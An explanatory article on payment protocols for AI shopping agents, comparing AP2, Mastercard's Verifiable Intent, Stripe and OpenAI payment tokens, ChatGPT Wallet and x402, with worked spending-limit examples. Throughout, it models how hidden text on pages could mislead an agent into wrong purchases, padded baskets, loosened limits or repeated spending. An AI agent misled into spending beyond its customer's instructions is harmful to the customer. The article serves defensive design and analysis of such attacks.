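The first version of AP2 revealed much more to merchants. When the customer gave the agent a task, the agent wrote an intent mandate, which could include a plain-language account of how it understood the request, the kinds of product wanted, the acceptable payment methods and an expiry time. In the flow for AP2 version 0.1, the agent sent this mandate to the merchant's agent after the customer confirmed it, and the merchant prepared a cart only after that.

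In one of the designers' examples, a customer wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, with a budget of $1,000. The merchant receives these instructions before it makes an offer. If it has suitable seats for $700, it knows that the customer would pay $300 more.

A critic in AP2's GitHub repository argued that only the customer and the shopping agent should see the intent mandate. The agent would turn it into ordinary product searches, the merchant would reply with a signed cart, and the agent would check the cart against the mandate. The critic argued that merchants don't need the customer's own words to search a catalogue, and that keeping the mandate private would also simplify disputes. If the agent bought the wrong thing, the customer would resolve it with the agent's provider. If the merchant failed to deliver, its signed cart would show what it had promised. A merchant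 that had seen the mandate could complicate the dispute by claiming that its offer was a fair reading of what the customer wanted.

The designers chose to send the merchant the mandate partly so that it can see when a customer's instructions are ambiguous. In the concert example, three sets of seats may fit the request, and the merchant can't know which the customer would prefer. It can then insist that the customer choose, which could prevent returns and complaints. The mandate also gives the merchant evidence that a real customer authorised the agent.

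The other example is a green jacket that is out of stock. The customer is willing to pay up to 20% more for it. When the merchant's agent learns this, it might look for a returned jacket or place a special order, then make a new offer at a higher price. Some customers would be glad to get the jacket. But a merchant who already has a green jacket in the stockroom could use the same information to charge more for it.

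The critic answered that the agent can pass on selected facts, such as a product category, a price range or a delivery date, without sharing the whole mandate. To prove its authority, the agent could supply a short proof that a valid mandate exists, without revealing the mandate's contents. This would work reasonably well for the concert and the jacket, since the customer could decide whether to mention the extra 20%.

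However, the proposal has a serious flaw in that it relies on the shopping agent to check that the cart fits the customer's instructions. If hidden text has misled the agent, it may approve a cart that violates them. The trusted surface provides another check when the customer is present, but there would be none when the customer is away. Withholding the full mandate from the merchant protects the customer's information, but it also prevents the merchant from helping to enforce the customer's limits.

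Version 0.2 divides the instructions instead. It has no intent mandate, and the new mandates have no standard field for the customer's request in plain language. When the customer is present, the merchant receives a mandate only after the customer has approved the final order. The merchant wrote that order, so it learns nothing new from the mandate about what the customer wanted. The designers also added "the items they are buying" to the information the protocol is meant to protect. Version 0.1 mentioned only the customer's prompts and personal payment details.

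When the customer is away, the merchant receives some of the limits in an open checkout mandate, so that its code can check the order against them. The agent is supposed to reveal only the limits that apply to the purchase. The $200 ceiling goes into the open payment mandate, which the credential provider checks. If the merchant can't tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an error and bring the customer back to approve the final order, so the concert seller can still ask about the seats.

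Separating the mandates removes the merchant's automatic access to the budget. But the agent and the merchant still exchange messages before checkout, and AP2 does not restrict what the agent writes in them. If the agent tells the merchant "my customer can go up to $200", it reveals the limit before anyone receives either mandate.

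## Spending limits signed in advance

A customer who is away when the agent buys can't review the final order on a trusted surface, so AP2 has them approve limits beforehand in two open mandates. The open checkout mandate limits what the agent may order and goes to the merchant. The open payment mandate limits how it may pay and goes to the credential provider. The intended uses include buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, or concert tickets as soon as they go on sale.

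AP2's *Flow Examples* gives roughly this sequence:

1. The agent tells the customer how it has understood the task and drafts the two open mandates.
2. The trusted surface displays the limits. The customer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. The customer can now leave.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant writes out the final order and signs it.
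4. The agent writes a closed mandate for the order and another for the payment, and signs both with a key of its own.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the payment against the limits and returns a payment token.
6. It sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the order against the limits on goods and asks its processor to collect the money.

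The agent's signature is valid in step 4 because each open mandate contains the agent's public key. Verifiers accept a closed mandate only if the holder of the matching private key signed it, so a thief who copies an open mandate can't spend with it. The closed mandate also includes a hash of the open one, which prevents anyone from pairing the closed mandate with an open one that has looser limits.

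These measures stop outsiders, but not an agent that misuses its own key. AP2 suggests, but doesn't require, having ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it, so that the language model can request a signature but can't produce one.

The agent also drafts the limits. If hidden text has already misled it, it could add a second shop to the list, or ask for twelve payments when the customer wanted one. The customer has to notice this in step 2, and a list of rules is harder to judge than a shoe's picture and price.

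### What a mandate can limit

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints on payments. The checkout mandate has two of its own.

| Constraint | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment is in the right currency, at or below the maximum, and not below any minimum |
| Allowed payees | The seller is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
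| Allowed payment initiation providers | The firm that starts a bank transfer is on the list |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment (a month, for example), and the number of payments is within any maximum |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones together stay within a total |
| Execution date | The payment date falls between two dates |
| Reference | The order falls under the open checkout mandate that the customer signed with this one |
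| Allowed merchants (checkout) | The shop is on the list |
| Line items (checkout) | The basket contains the permitted products in the right quantities, and nothing else |

AP2 requires the reference in every open payment mandate, but the other constraints are optional. If the two open mandates contained only that reference and an amount range, the agent could pay any seller with any card it can access. AP2 recommends giving each open mandate the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

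A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. Mastercard's framework has the same rule. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension to that framework, explains that a limit nobody can evaluate leaves the agent's authority unbounded. The drawback is that a new kind of limit works only with verifiers that support it.

### A $200 ceiling for one hour

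AP2's sample data include the purchase of the gold sneakers in the customer's absence. The open payment mandate dates from 02:12:37 UTC on 28 April 2026 and expires 3,600 seconds later. It sets a maximum of 20,000 cents, permits one seller and refers to the open checkout mandate, which permits one pair of the sneakers. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for 19,900 cents. The payment passes these checks:

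- **Key:** the key that signed the payment is the one in the open mandate.
- **Time:** 13 seconds is less than 3,600.
- **Amount:** 19,900 is between 0 and 20,000.
- **Seller:** the payee is the one on the list.
- **Order:** the hash of the open checkout mandate matches the reference. The payment processor checks this with a hash that the merchant supplies.

The merchant separately checks that the basket contains one pair of those sneakers. If the price had risen to $205, the amount check would have failed, and any payment after 03:12:37 would also have failed.

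The example doesn't list any payment instruments, so the limits would not stop the agent from charging a different card. The agent's provider, not the customer, signed the open mandates, so the credential provider has only that company's claim that the customer agreed to $200.

### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard announced a similar framework, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. It developed the framework with Google and aligned it with AP2. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents it as a single record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. For purchases in the customer's absence, the draft of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) has three layers:

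| Layer | Who signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Email address, last four digits of the card, public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| 2 | Customer's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The final payment and the final order | About five minutes |

Each layer contains the public key needed to verify the signature on the next. A verifier that trusts the credential provider can follow the keys from the card to the customer's device, and from there to the agent. If the customer is present, two layers are enough. The customer's device then signs the final order and payment, with a signature valid for about 15 minutes.

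The agent splits layer 3 into a payment part and an order part. The payment part goes to the card network and contains the final payment values, the card and a transaction ID. The order part goes to the merchant and contains the signed order. The transaction ID equals the hash of the order, so the two parts can be matched in a dispute, as AP2's closed mandates can. In one of Mastercard's examples, a customer asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop. The network needs to know what the agent paid the shop, but not which racket the agent chose.

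Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is stricter than AP2 in two ways. The customer's own device signs the limits, so no agent provider signs on the customer's behalf. Verifiable Intent also gives each layer a lifetime, so someone who steals a final payment has about five minutes to use it. The closed payment mandate in AP2's sneaker example has no expiry time of its own.

### Why amounts are easier to enforce than colours

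Mastercard separates limits that a machine can enforce (amount, payee and merchant) from descriptions that are only informational (product name, brand, colour and size).

Any verifier can check that a price of 19,900 is below a limit of 20,000. Colour is harder to check because one shop might describe a shoe as gold and another might call the same shoe champagne. Sizes vary between brands, and an order has no field that measures quality. A language model could judge these things, but the same hidden text that can mislead the agent could also mislead a verifier that relied on one.

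AP2 avoids part of this problem by using product codes. Its line items constraint lists the exact products the customer would accept, such as one pair of shoes, in either a red or a blue style, and one pair of socks. An order for the red shoes and the socks passes, but an order for both pairs of shoes does not.

Checking this is slightly harder than it looks. Suppose a customer wants one pair that may be red or blue, and another pair that must be red. The basket holds one red pair and one blue pair. A program that assigns the red pair to the first requirement finds nothing left for the other, although the basket is fine. AP2 suggests treating the check as a flow problem. The program links each requirement to the items that would satisfy it, and finds the largest number of items it can assign without using any item or requirement twice. The basket passes if

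maximum flow = total quantity required = total quantity ordered

All three equal 2 here. If hidden text made the agent add a $1 keyring, the quantity ordered would rise to 3 but the flow would stay at 2, so the merchant's code would reject the basket.

Product codes enforce colour and size only if the customer has chosen particular products in advance, so they don't help with a request like "find me a comfortable pair for under $200". The merchant also has a conflict of interest, because it both assigns the codes and runs the check. A dishonest shop that planted the hidden text could accept the wrong basket, and the credential provider couldn't object because it never sees the items. The limits on amount and payee are more dependable because a company other than the seller checks them.

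Even an enforceable limit can be out of date. Borthwick and Msebenzi note that a mandate may still be valid when the wallet behind it is empty, and propose that an outside party sign a fresh statement about such conditions before each payment. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) describes a similar check by the merchant. Just before an action, the merchant's software checks whether the facts behind its earlier decision, such as price, stock and spending authority, have changed. In seven test scenarios, the software permitted an action at first, but refused to proceed without a new decision once a relevant fact had changed. The scenarios were synthetic and Sfiris wrote the rules for them in advance, so the results don't measure how often a real shop would overlook a relevant fact.

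### The most a misled agent can spend

AP2 accepts that prompt injection may cause an agent to buy the wrong thing, but holds that the constraints keep the worst-case losses "strictly bounded". The bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a customer allows up to $200 per purchase, once a month, 12 times, with a total budget of $1,000. Without the budget, the agent could spend 12 × $200 = $2,400. With it:

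maximum loss = min(12 × $200, $1,000) = $1,000

An agent that wasted the full $200 every month would exhaust the budget with its fifth purchase, four months after the first. The actual loss would be smaller if the goods were worth something or the customer won a dispute.

How much an agent can spend depends heavily on which constraints the mandate includes. AP2 also allows recurrence "on demand", with no fixed interval. If a mandate combines this with a $200 maximum per purchase but has no budget and no maximum number of purchases, only the expiry time limits the total. An agent that made one $200 purchase a minute could spend $12,000 in an hour.

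AP2's rule for counting purchases is also ambiguous. The maximum must be at least equal to "the current occurrences". If a verifier counts only completed purchases, the count is still 12 at the thirteenth attempt, so a maximum of 12 allows that purchase too. Without a budget, the agent could then spend up to $2,600, not $2,400.

Under Mastercard's lifetimes, a single signature could not cover this arrangement, because twelve monthly purchases take at least 11 months and the customer's layer lasts 30 days at most. The customer would have to sign again about once a month, and each signature would put only one or two purchases at risk.

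AP2's documentation also mixes units. It defines the amount range as a whole number of cents, and the sneaker example accordingly writes $200 as 20,000. But the short example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number. The budget field is a "number" with no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. These inconsistencies were still in the documentation in late August 2026, four months after the release of version 0.2.

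Some of the resulting errors would be harmless. If an agent writes 200.00 for $200 and the verifier reads the number as cents, the ceiling becomes $2 and the purchase fails. The opposite mistake is dangerous. If the agent writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the verifier reads it as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000. AP2 could prevent this by using whole cents in every field.

### Who keeps the running total

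A credential provider can check a $200 maximum from one payment, but it needs information about all the earlier payments to check a budget. AP2 states that evaluating a budget "requires tracking the total amount spent", but does not specify who must do this.

With one credential provider, the answer is fairly obvious, because that provider verifies every payment under the mandate. But a mandate can allow several payment instruments. AP2's example lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system, and different companies may well hold the two.

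Suppose two providers each hold an allowed card, and both receive the mandate with the $1,000 budget. The agent makes a $200 purchase with each card every month. Each provider sees one purchase a month and a total of $1,000 after five months, so as far as either can tell, it has followed the rules. The customer has lost $2,000. Without the budget, each provider would allow 12 purchases, for a combined total of $4,800.

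The agent receives all the receipts, but AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. Ordinary code run by the agent's provider could keep the total if the credential providers trusted that company. A card network could also do so if both cards were on its network and it received every mandate, but this wouldn't work for a card and a UPI account. A shared counter would need only the mandate's hash and the amount of each payment, not the seller's identity or details of the goods.

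The simplest solution is to allow only one card per mandate. A customer who wants to use two cards can sign two mandates with a budget of $500 each. Each provider can then enforce its own limit, and the total stays at $1,000, but the agent can't use money left over on one card for a purchase on the other.

Replacing a mandate can also let an agent exceed its budget. According to its documentation, the payments company Dakota used to record spending per mandate, so when a customer cancelled one and created another to change a limit, the agent "silently" received a fresh budget. Dakota now lets customers amend a mandate without resetting the total. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left. Dakota also subtracts scheduled payments that have not yet gone through, and keeps one total per payee and another for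 all payees together.

AP2 also counts spending separately for each mandate, so a customer who signs a second $1,000 mandate while the first is still valid has authorised $2,000. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let customers manage their active mandates and notify them of purchases. However, removing a mandate from the agent's app does not invalidate its signature, so a credential provider that hasn't received notice of the cancellation may accept the mandate until it expires.

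### Using one mandate twice

The sneaker mandate has no budget and no recurrence constraint because the customer wanted one pair. But its $200 maximum doesn't stop the agent from signing a new closed mandate for a second $199 pair from the same shop, and both payments pass the amount, seller and time checks. Ten orders in the hour would cost $1,990. The reference to the open checkout mandate doesn't prevent this, because all ten orders fall under that mandate.

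AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Taken literally, the rule would also prevent the recurring purchases that AP2 allows elsewhere, so it presumably applies only to mandates for a single purchase.

The bigger problem is that AP2's security page assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, which the same page treats as a potential attacker. The wording could be a slip, since AP2's implementation advice makes the code that guards the agent's key responsible for preventing double spending. But that code is also on the agent's side. The companies that release the money (credential providers, networks and processors) "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

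*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) had proposed such a check in February, while AP2 was still at version 0.1. The paper covers ordinary faults as well as attacks. An agent that gets no reply may send the same payment again, and payment data may end up in logs where someone can copy them. The proposed verifier sits between the agent and the merchant or payment company, and checks two things besides the signature and the expiry time.

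The context check makes sure that the mandate is for this task and this merchant. The verifier computes

H = SHA-256(task || agent || merchant || scope)

from the request it has received, and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate. If someone redirects the payment to another shop, the hashes differ.

The consume-once check uses a nonce, a value that appears in only one mandate. The verifier looks up the nonce in a register, rejects the payment if the nonce is already there, and otherwise records it. The lookup and the recording have to be a single step, because otherwise the verifier could look up two copies that arrive together before recording either, and accept both.

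Lan and colleagues wrote the verifier in Python and tested it with simulated agent traffic and a mock merchant, against a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times. They tried three attacks: repeating a payment in the same context, repeating it in another context, and redirecting it. The full verifier stopped all three, while the baseline stopped none. In a test with 5,000 requests, the full verifier rejected no legitimate ones. When they switched off one check at a time, the consume-once check alone stopped only repeats in the same context, and the context check alone stopped only the other two attacks.

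These perfect scores are expected, since code that rejects every repeated nonce will stop an attack that repeats one. The study's latency measurements are more informative. At 10,000 requests per second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds. Checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, took about 2.5 milliseconds of that, so the two new checks added little more than a millisecond.

The register peaked at about 12 MB, but that test lasted only ten seconds. At 10,000 requests per second, this is 100,000 entries of about 120 bytes each. The proposed design remembers each nonce for 60 seconds, so under a steady load it would hold 600,000 entries, or about 72 MB, which is still a small amount of memory.

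A 60-second memory is enough for a closed mandate that is itself valid for only 60 seconds. It does not stop a misled agent from signing a new closed mandate with a new nonce under the same open mandate. To prevent this, the verifier would have to keep a record of the open mandate until it expires. At 10,000 agent purchases per second, the register would need 36 million entries, or about 4.3 GB, for one-hour mandates and about 3 TB for 30-day mandates. Few credential providers handle anything close to that rate, so the real figures would be far lower.

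Consume-once checks must also handle legitimate retries. If the connection fails after the verifier records the nonce, the customer has no sneakers and the agent's second attempt looks like an attack. The verifier could return the result of the first attempt instead of just rejecting the retry. A single verifier used by both the merchant and the payment company would also reduce privacy, because it would have access to both the order and the payment, which AP2's separate mandates are meant to prevent. Each company could avoid this by running its own verifier.

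Version 0.2 of AP2 has since added much of the context check by requiring the payment to match a permitted seller and a particular order. Consume-once remains optional for the payment companies. Making it compulsory for credential providers would close most of the gap with little extra effort. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that neither check helps if prompt injection leads an agent to use a valid mandate once, for the wrong purchase.

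### Smaller limits or fewer approvals

Tighter limits reduce the possible loss but require the customer to approve more often. If the 12 monthly purchases of up to $200 have no budget, one mandate for the whole year puts $2,400 at risk before the customer's next approval. Quarterly mandates put $600 at risk at a time but require four approvals a year, and monthly mandates put $200 at risk but require twelve.

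More approval requests help only if the customer reads them. Someone who has approved eleven identical requests may not look closely at the twelfth, and could miss a wrong item put there by a misled agent. AP2's documentation has no data on how often agents would need to ask for approval or how carefully people would read the requests. In the survey, only about one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase alone. This suggests that most want some say, but the survey measured their preferences, not how well they check purchases.

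Asking only about doubtful purchases reduces the number of requests. AP2 allows this when a merchant or credential provider can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit. Fourez similarly expects merchants to use Verifiable Intent to judge whether they need extra confirmation. The merchant then makes part of the decision, even though it has a reason not to interrupt a sale.

Covenant, a small agent payment project, sets a soft limit on each payment and a hard limit on total spending. If a payment exceeds only the soft limit, the agent pauses and asks the customer to approve that one payment or cancel it. A blockchain enforces the hard limit, so spending cannot exceed it even with the customer's approval.

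For the monthly purchases, this would mean a soft limit of $200 and a hard budget of $1,000. If the sneakers went up to $205, the customer would get one question. In AP2, a payment over the maximum fails, and the agent has to ask for a new mandate. Customers who expect this may set the maximum well above the likely price, which lets a misled agent spend more on every purchase.

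## Payment tokens limited to one seller and one amount

A signed mandate protects the customer only if the companies that receive it enforce its limits. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe put the limits in the payment credential instead, so that the processor refuses any charge outside them. They released their Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after AP2. Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, used the protocol. Fortune (2025) reported that at launch the customer had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase.

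ACP keeps card data out of the messages about the order. ChatGPT and the merchant first finalise the basket, delivery and total. OpenAI then obtains a payment token and passes it to the merchant, which charges it through its usual processor.

### Who sets the limits

The first such token was Stripe's Shared Payment Token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes it as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the Stripe account of the "agent", meaning the company that runs the shopping agent, such as OpenAI. That company creates the token and chooses the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry time. Stripe instructs the company to set the maximum to the transaction total. The company can also add an identifier that links the token to a particular cart.

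The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lets one seller collect up to $10 within 24 hours of the token's creation. Stripe records how much the seller has collected and deactivates the token when the total reaches the maximum. AP2 does not specify who should keep the running total under a mandate, but Stripe is the clear choice for this token because it has no value until Stripe processes it.

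Central record-keeping also makes cancellation simple. The agent's company can revoke a token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it, and Stripe notifies both of them. Revocation works even if a notice isn't delivered, unlike cancelling an AP2 mandate. The drawback is that Stripe has to take part in every payment and learns about each one. Revocation also can't undo a completed charge, so the customer would need a refund.

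OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* extends the design to other processors. OpenAI sends the processor the card details and an "allowance", and gets back a token. The allowance must name the merchant, the checkout session, the currency, the maximum amount and the expiry time, and it covers only one purchase.

Some of the largest merchants store card numbers in their own vaults and can receive card details directly from OpenAI, without a separate processor. The merchant's vault then issues the token and enforces its limits, although the merchant is one of the parties those limits are meant to restrain. OpenAI prefers to send a network token, which is a substitute number from the card network, but sends the real card number if the card doesn't support network tokens.

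### The $199 purchase with a Shared Payment Token

OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the documentation for merchants, describes the checkout in enough detail to follow the gold sneakers through it. With a merchant that uses Stripe, the purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant sends OpenAI a regular feed of its products. The customer asks ChatGPT for sneakers and picks the gold pair from the results.
2. ChatGPT sends the merchant the product's ID, the quantity and the delivery address. The merchant opens a checkout session and replies with the delivery options, the tax and a total of $199.
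3. The customer reads the order in ChatGPT and clicks "Buy".
4. OpenAI creates a token for this seller with a maximum of 19,900 cents.
5. OpenAI asks the merchant to complete the order and supplies the token.
6. The merchant asks Stripe to charge $199. Stripe checks the token's limits and submits the charge to the card network and the issuer.
7. The merchant confirms the order to ChatGPT, and later reports changes such as a refund.

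If the merchant tries to charge $205, the payment fails. A thief who copies the token can't use it at another shop. Because the token's maximum equals the price, the merchant doesn't learn that the customer would have paid $200.

The parties then hold the following information:

| | OpenAI | Merchant | Stripe | Card network and issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Yes | Yes | Not needed for the token | No |
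| Delivery address | Yes | Yes | Not needed for the token | No |
| Card number | Yes, or a substitute | Last four digits | Yes, or a substitute | Yes |
| Seller and amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's request to the agent | Yes | No | No | No |

The merchant also gets the card's brand, country and expiry date and the billing name, according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*. Neither side's record of the token has a field for the items being bought. Both have a free-form metadata field, though, and if the agent's company wrote "gold sneakers, size 9" in it, Stripe would get the order as well. Payments over x402 leak medical details through the same kind of free-form field.

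OpenAI learns by far the most. It collects the customer's name, address and payment details, has the conversation that led to the purchase, and is notified of refunds and charge-backs. VentureBeat reported OpenAI's assurance at launch that merchants would receive only the minimum data needed for the transaction. This limits what merchants learn about the customer, but it does not reduce what OpenAI collects.

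### What the limits leave open

These limits restrict only whoever receives the token. The company that creates it can immediately create another, and nothing in the token limits the agent's total spending.

The user's click on "Buy" therefore matters more than the token. If ordinary code creates a token only after the click, hidden text on a product page can influence what ChatGPT recommends but can't trigger a payment without that click. If the language model could create tokens itself, hidden text could also mislead it into creating one for the wrong seller or amount.

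A token also contains little information about the goods. AP2's payment mandate includes a hash of the order, but an ACP allowance identifies the order only by its checkout session ID, which stays the same when the contents of the session change, such as when a customer switches to faster delivery. If a dishonest merchant replaces the gold sneakers with a cheaper pair after the click and leaves the price at $199, the seller, session and amount still match, and the charge succeeds.

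To settle the resulting dispute, someone would have to compare the merchant's records with OpenAI's. OpenAI signs its requests to merchants, which helps establish what it ordered. But the customer has signed nothing, so the only evidence of what the customer saw on the screen is OpenAI's own account. In AP2's trusted agent provider model, the agent's company at least signs a mandate for the specific order.

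Stripe can give the seller risk scores with the token. These scores estimate how likely it is that the card is stolen, a bot is using it, the issuer will decline it, or the customer will dispute the charge as fraud. If an agent picked the wrong shoes for a customer with a genuine card and a good payment history, the scores would probably still show low risk.

### Tokens for registered agents

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce a day later. Both build on the network tokens that phone wallets already use, and both issue the token to a particular agent. In outline:

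1. The company behind the agent registers with the card network, which vets it.
2. The customer adds a card. The issuer can first check that the customer is the cardholder, for instance with a one-time code or in its banking app.
3. The network creates a token for that card and that agent.
4. When the agent pays, it presents the token with a code that is good for one transaction. The network checks both, looks up the real card and asks the issuer to approve the charge.

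The registration lets the network tell the issuer that an agent is paying, and lets it shut off one agent's token without cancelling the card.

Network tokens are broader than Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe's Viraj Gupta describes network tokens that an agent can use with any seller that accepts agent payments. The agent's company stores a network token with Stripe once and uses it for many purchases, so the limit to one seller and one amount has to come from something else, such as a Shared Payment Token for each sale or rules that the network enforces.

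A network can enforce only the parts of a customer's intent that appear in a payment message, although Gupta calls the network tokens "scoped to the customer's intent". Electronic Payments International reports that the controls Visa has in mind for purchases through OpenAI are spending limits, merchant category restrictions, approval requirements, real-time authorisation and fraud monitoring. A merchant category describes the shop rather than the items bought, and a department store has one category for everything it sells. A rule that allows only shoe shops would stop a misled agent from buying a television at an electronics store, but not from buying the wrong shoes. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to close part of this gap by giving the merchant and the network signed limits to check.

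### How a shop recognises an agent

Many online shops try to block automated checkouts because bots test stolen cards and buy up scarce goods. A shop that wants sales from shopping agents has to tell them apart from these bots. Visa published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops do this.

The agent's company registers a public key, and the agent signs each web request with the matching private key. The signature covers the page's address, the time, a single-use value, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop, or the firm that filters its traffic, looks up the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copies a signed request can't reuse it at another shop, because the address would be wrong, or at the same shop, because the shop has already seen the single-use value. Visa also announced an Agentic Directory and an Agent Score in June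 2026, according to DigitalToday.

The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a general method for signing requests from bots. Either one gives a shop good evidence of which company's agent is visiting. But an agent that has followed instructions in hidden text still signs its requests the same way, so the shop can't tell from the signature whether the agent is still doing what its customer asked.

### Purchases in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

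Instant Checkout started with US sellers on Etsy, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026, about five months after launch. The Keyword, citing The Information, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Instant Checkout was "transitioning to apps", meaning retailers' own apps within ChatGPT. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) expected ACP to remain in use in those apps.

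The reasons seem to have been commercial and practical, and none of the accounts cited here identifies the token as a cause. *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that the process was prone to errors and that merchants balked at OpenAI's fee of 4% of each sale, which is $7.96 on the sneakers. Customers may also have disliked it. *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026) cites Walmart's finding that the conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT was a third of the rate when customers were sent to Walmart's website. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkout, because people who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy.

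On 10 June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a partnership to bring its payments to OpenAI's products. Visa's chief product officer, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a customer asking ChatGPT to find and buy wireless headphones for under $150. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that there was no launch date, price or product yet. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two companies didn't know exactly what customers would see. Forestell told Fortune (2026) that Visa expected people to approve most purchases themselves at first.

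Five months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announced the product, a wallet developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. So far only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use it. They do so through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, each of which has its own browser and cloud computer.

*OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026) reviews the terms and privacy notice of ChatGPT Wallet. The customer types the card number into a payment processor's separate form, and OpenAI receives only a tokenised payment method and limited details such as the last four digits. This is a clear improvement on the Delegated Payment Spec, under which OpenAI may handle the card number. The agent then fills a basket on the shop's ordinary website. An approval screen shows the shop, items, total, card and delivery details, and the customer approves the purchase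 with a face or fingerprint scan.

The card network issues a token only after that. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the agent enters on the shop's payment page as a person would. The receipt may therefore show different last digits from the customer's card. In OpenAI's demonstration, a customer asks for a gift of around $100, the agent suggests a $59.97 set of herbs, and the customer approves a total of $66.30.

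The shop doesn't have to install anything, which removes one of the obstacles that held back SET and Instant Checkout. But it also means the shop no longer sends OpenAI a structured order, as it did under ACP, so the approval screen presumably relies on what the agent found on the checkout page. If hidden text on that page misleads the agent about which sneakers are in the basket, the customer could see the gold pair on the screen and pay for a different pair.

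The agent also holds a working card number for a short time. Under the wallet's terms, an approval covers only the shop, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen, and the customer has to approve again if anything important changes before payment. These terms can't stop a misled agent from typing the number into a fraudulent shop's page, but the card network can block the resulting charge if it ties the token to the approved shop and total and declines everything else.

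The tokens work with existing checkouts, but a shop's fraud filters may still decline the purchase (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI asks sites to accept requests signed with Web Bot Auth. According to Park, OpenAI also asks shops' risk systems to read signals about the customer from the Forwarded header, a part of a web request that usually carries the network address of the original device. The shop's fraud checks may therefore receive information about the customer's own connection even though the agent does the browsing.

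Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that United Airlines had said that week it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

OpenAI expects customers eventually to delegate purchases entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. A card network could enforce all three limits without knowing what is in the basket. The approval screen is the only point at which anyone checks the sneakers' colour and size for the customer, and delegated purchases would remove it.

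## Agents that hold their own funds

Some agents have their own wallets and pay by signing transfers of digital currency, so no card issuer can decline the payment. The currency is usually a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, records who owns each token. Anyone with the wallet's private key can move the money, so it matters whether the agent has the key or must ask a wallet service to sign.

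The clinic's agent in the earlier example bought its ten-cent report through x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Coinbase reports that its platform has processed more than 100 million x402 payments. A foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, took over the protocol in July 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The protocol can also support cards, but Coinbase's *How x402 works* lists USDC, a dollar stablecoin, as the most common means of payment.

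### Paying for a ten-cent report

The x402 specification and x402's *Facilitator* describe the steps, which go like this for the clinic:

1. The agent requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a web status code like the familiar 404. It adds the price, the currency, the blockchain and the wallet address to pay. USDC amounts are in millionths of a dollar, so ten cents is 100,000.
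3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that names the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start and end time, and a single-use nonce. The agent repeats its request with this attached.
4. The server forwards the authorisation to the facilitator. The facilitator checks the signature, the balance, the amount, the time and the match with the seller's quote, and simulates the transfer.
5. The server prepares the report and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, where the currency's smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) moves the ten cents.
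6. The server sends the agent the report and a receipt.

The facilitator never holds the money. It can't redirect the payment or raise the amount, because either change would invalidate the signature. The smart contract rejects a reused nonce, so nobody can use the same authorisation twice. The authorisation in the specification's example expires after 65 seconds.

These checks mainly protect the seller. On Ethereum-type blockchains, the amount check requires the payment to "meet or exceed" the price, so it would not catch an agent that signed for $100 instead of ten cents. The check that the payment matches the quote might catch this, but the specification lists an error code only for paying too little. On the Solana blockchain, the amount must equal the price.

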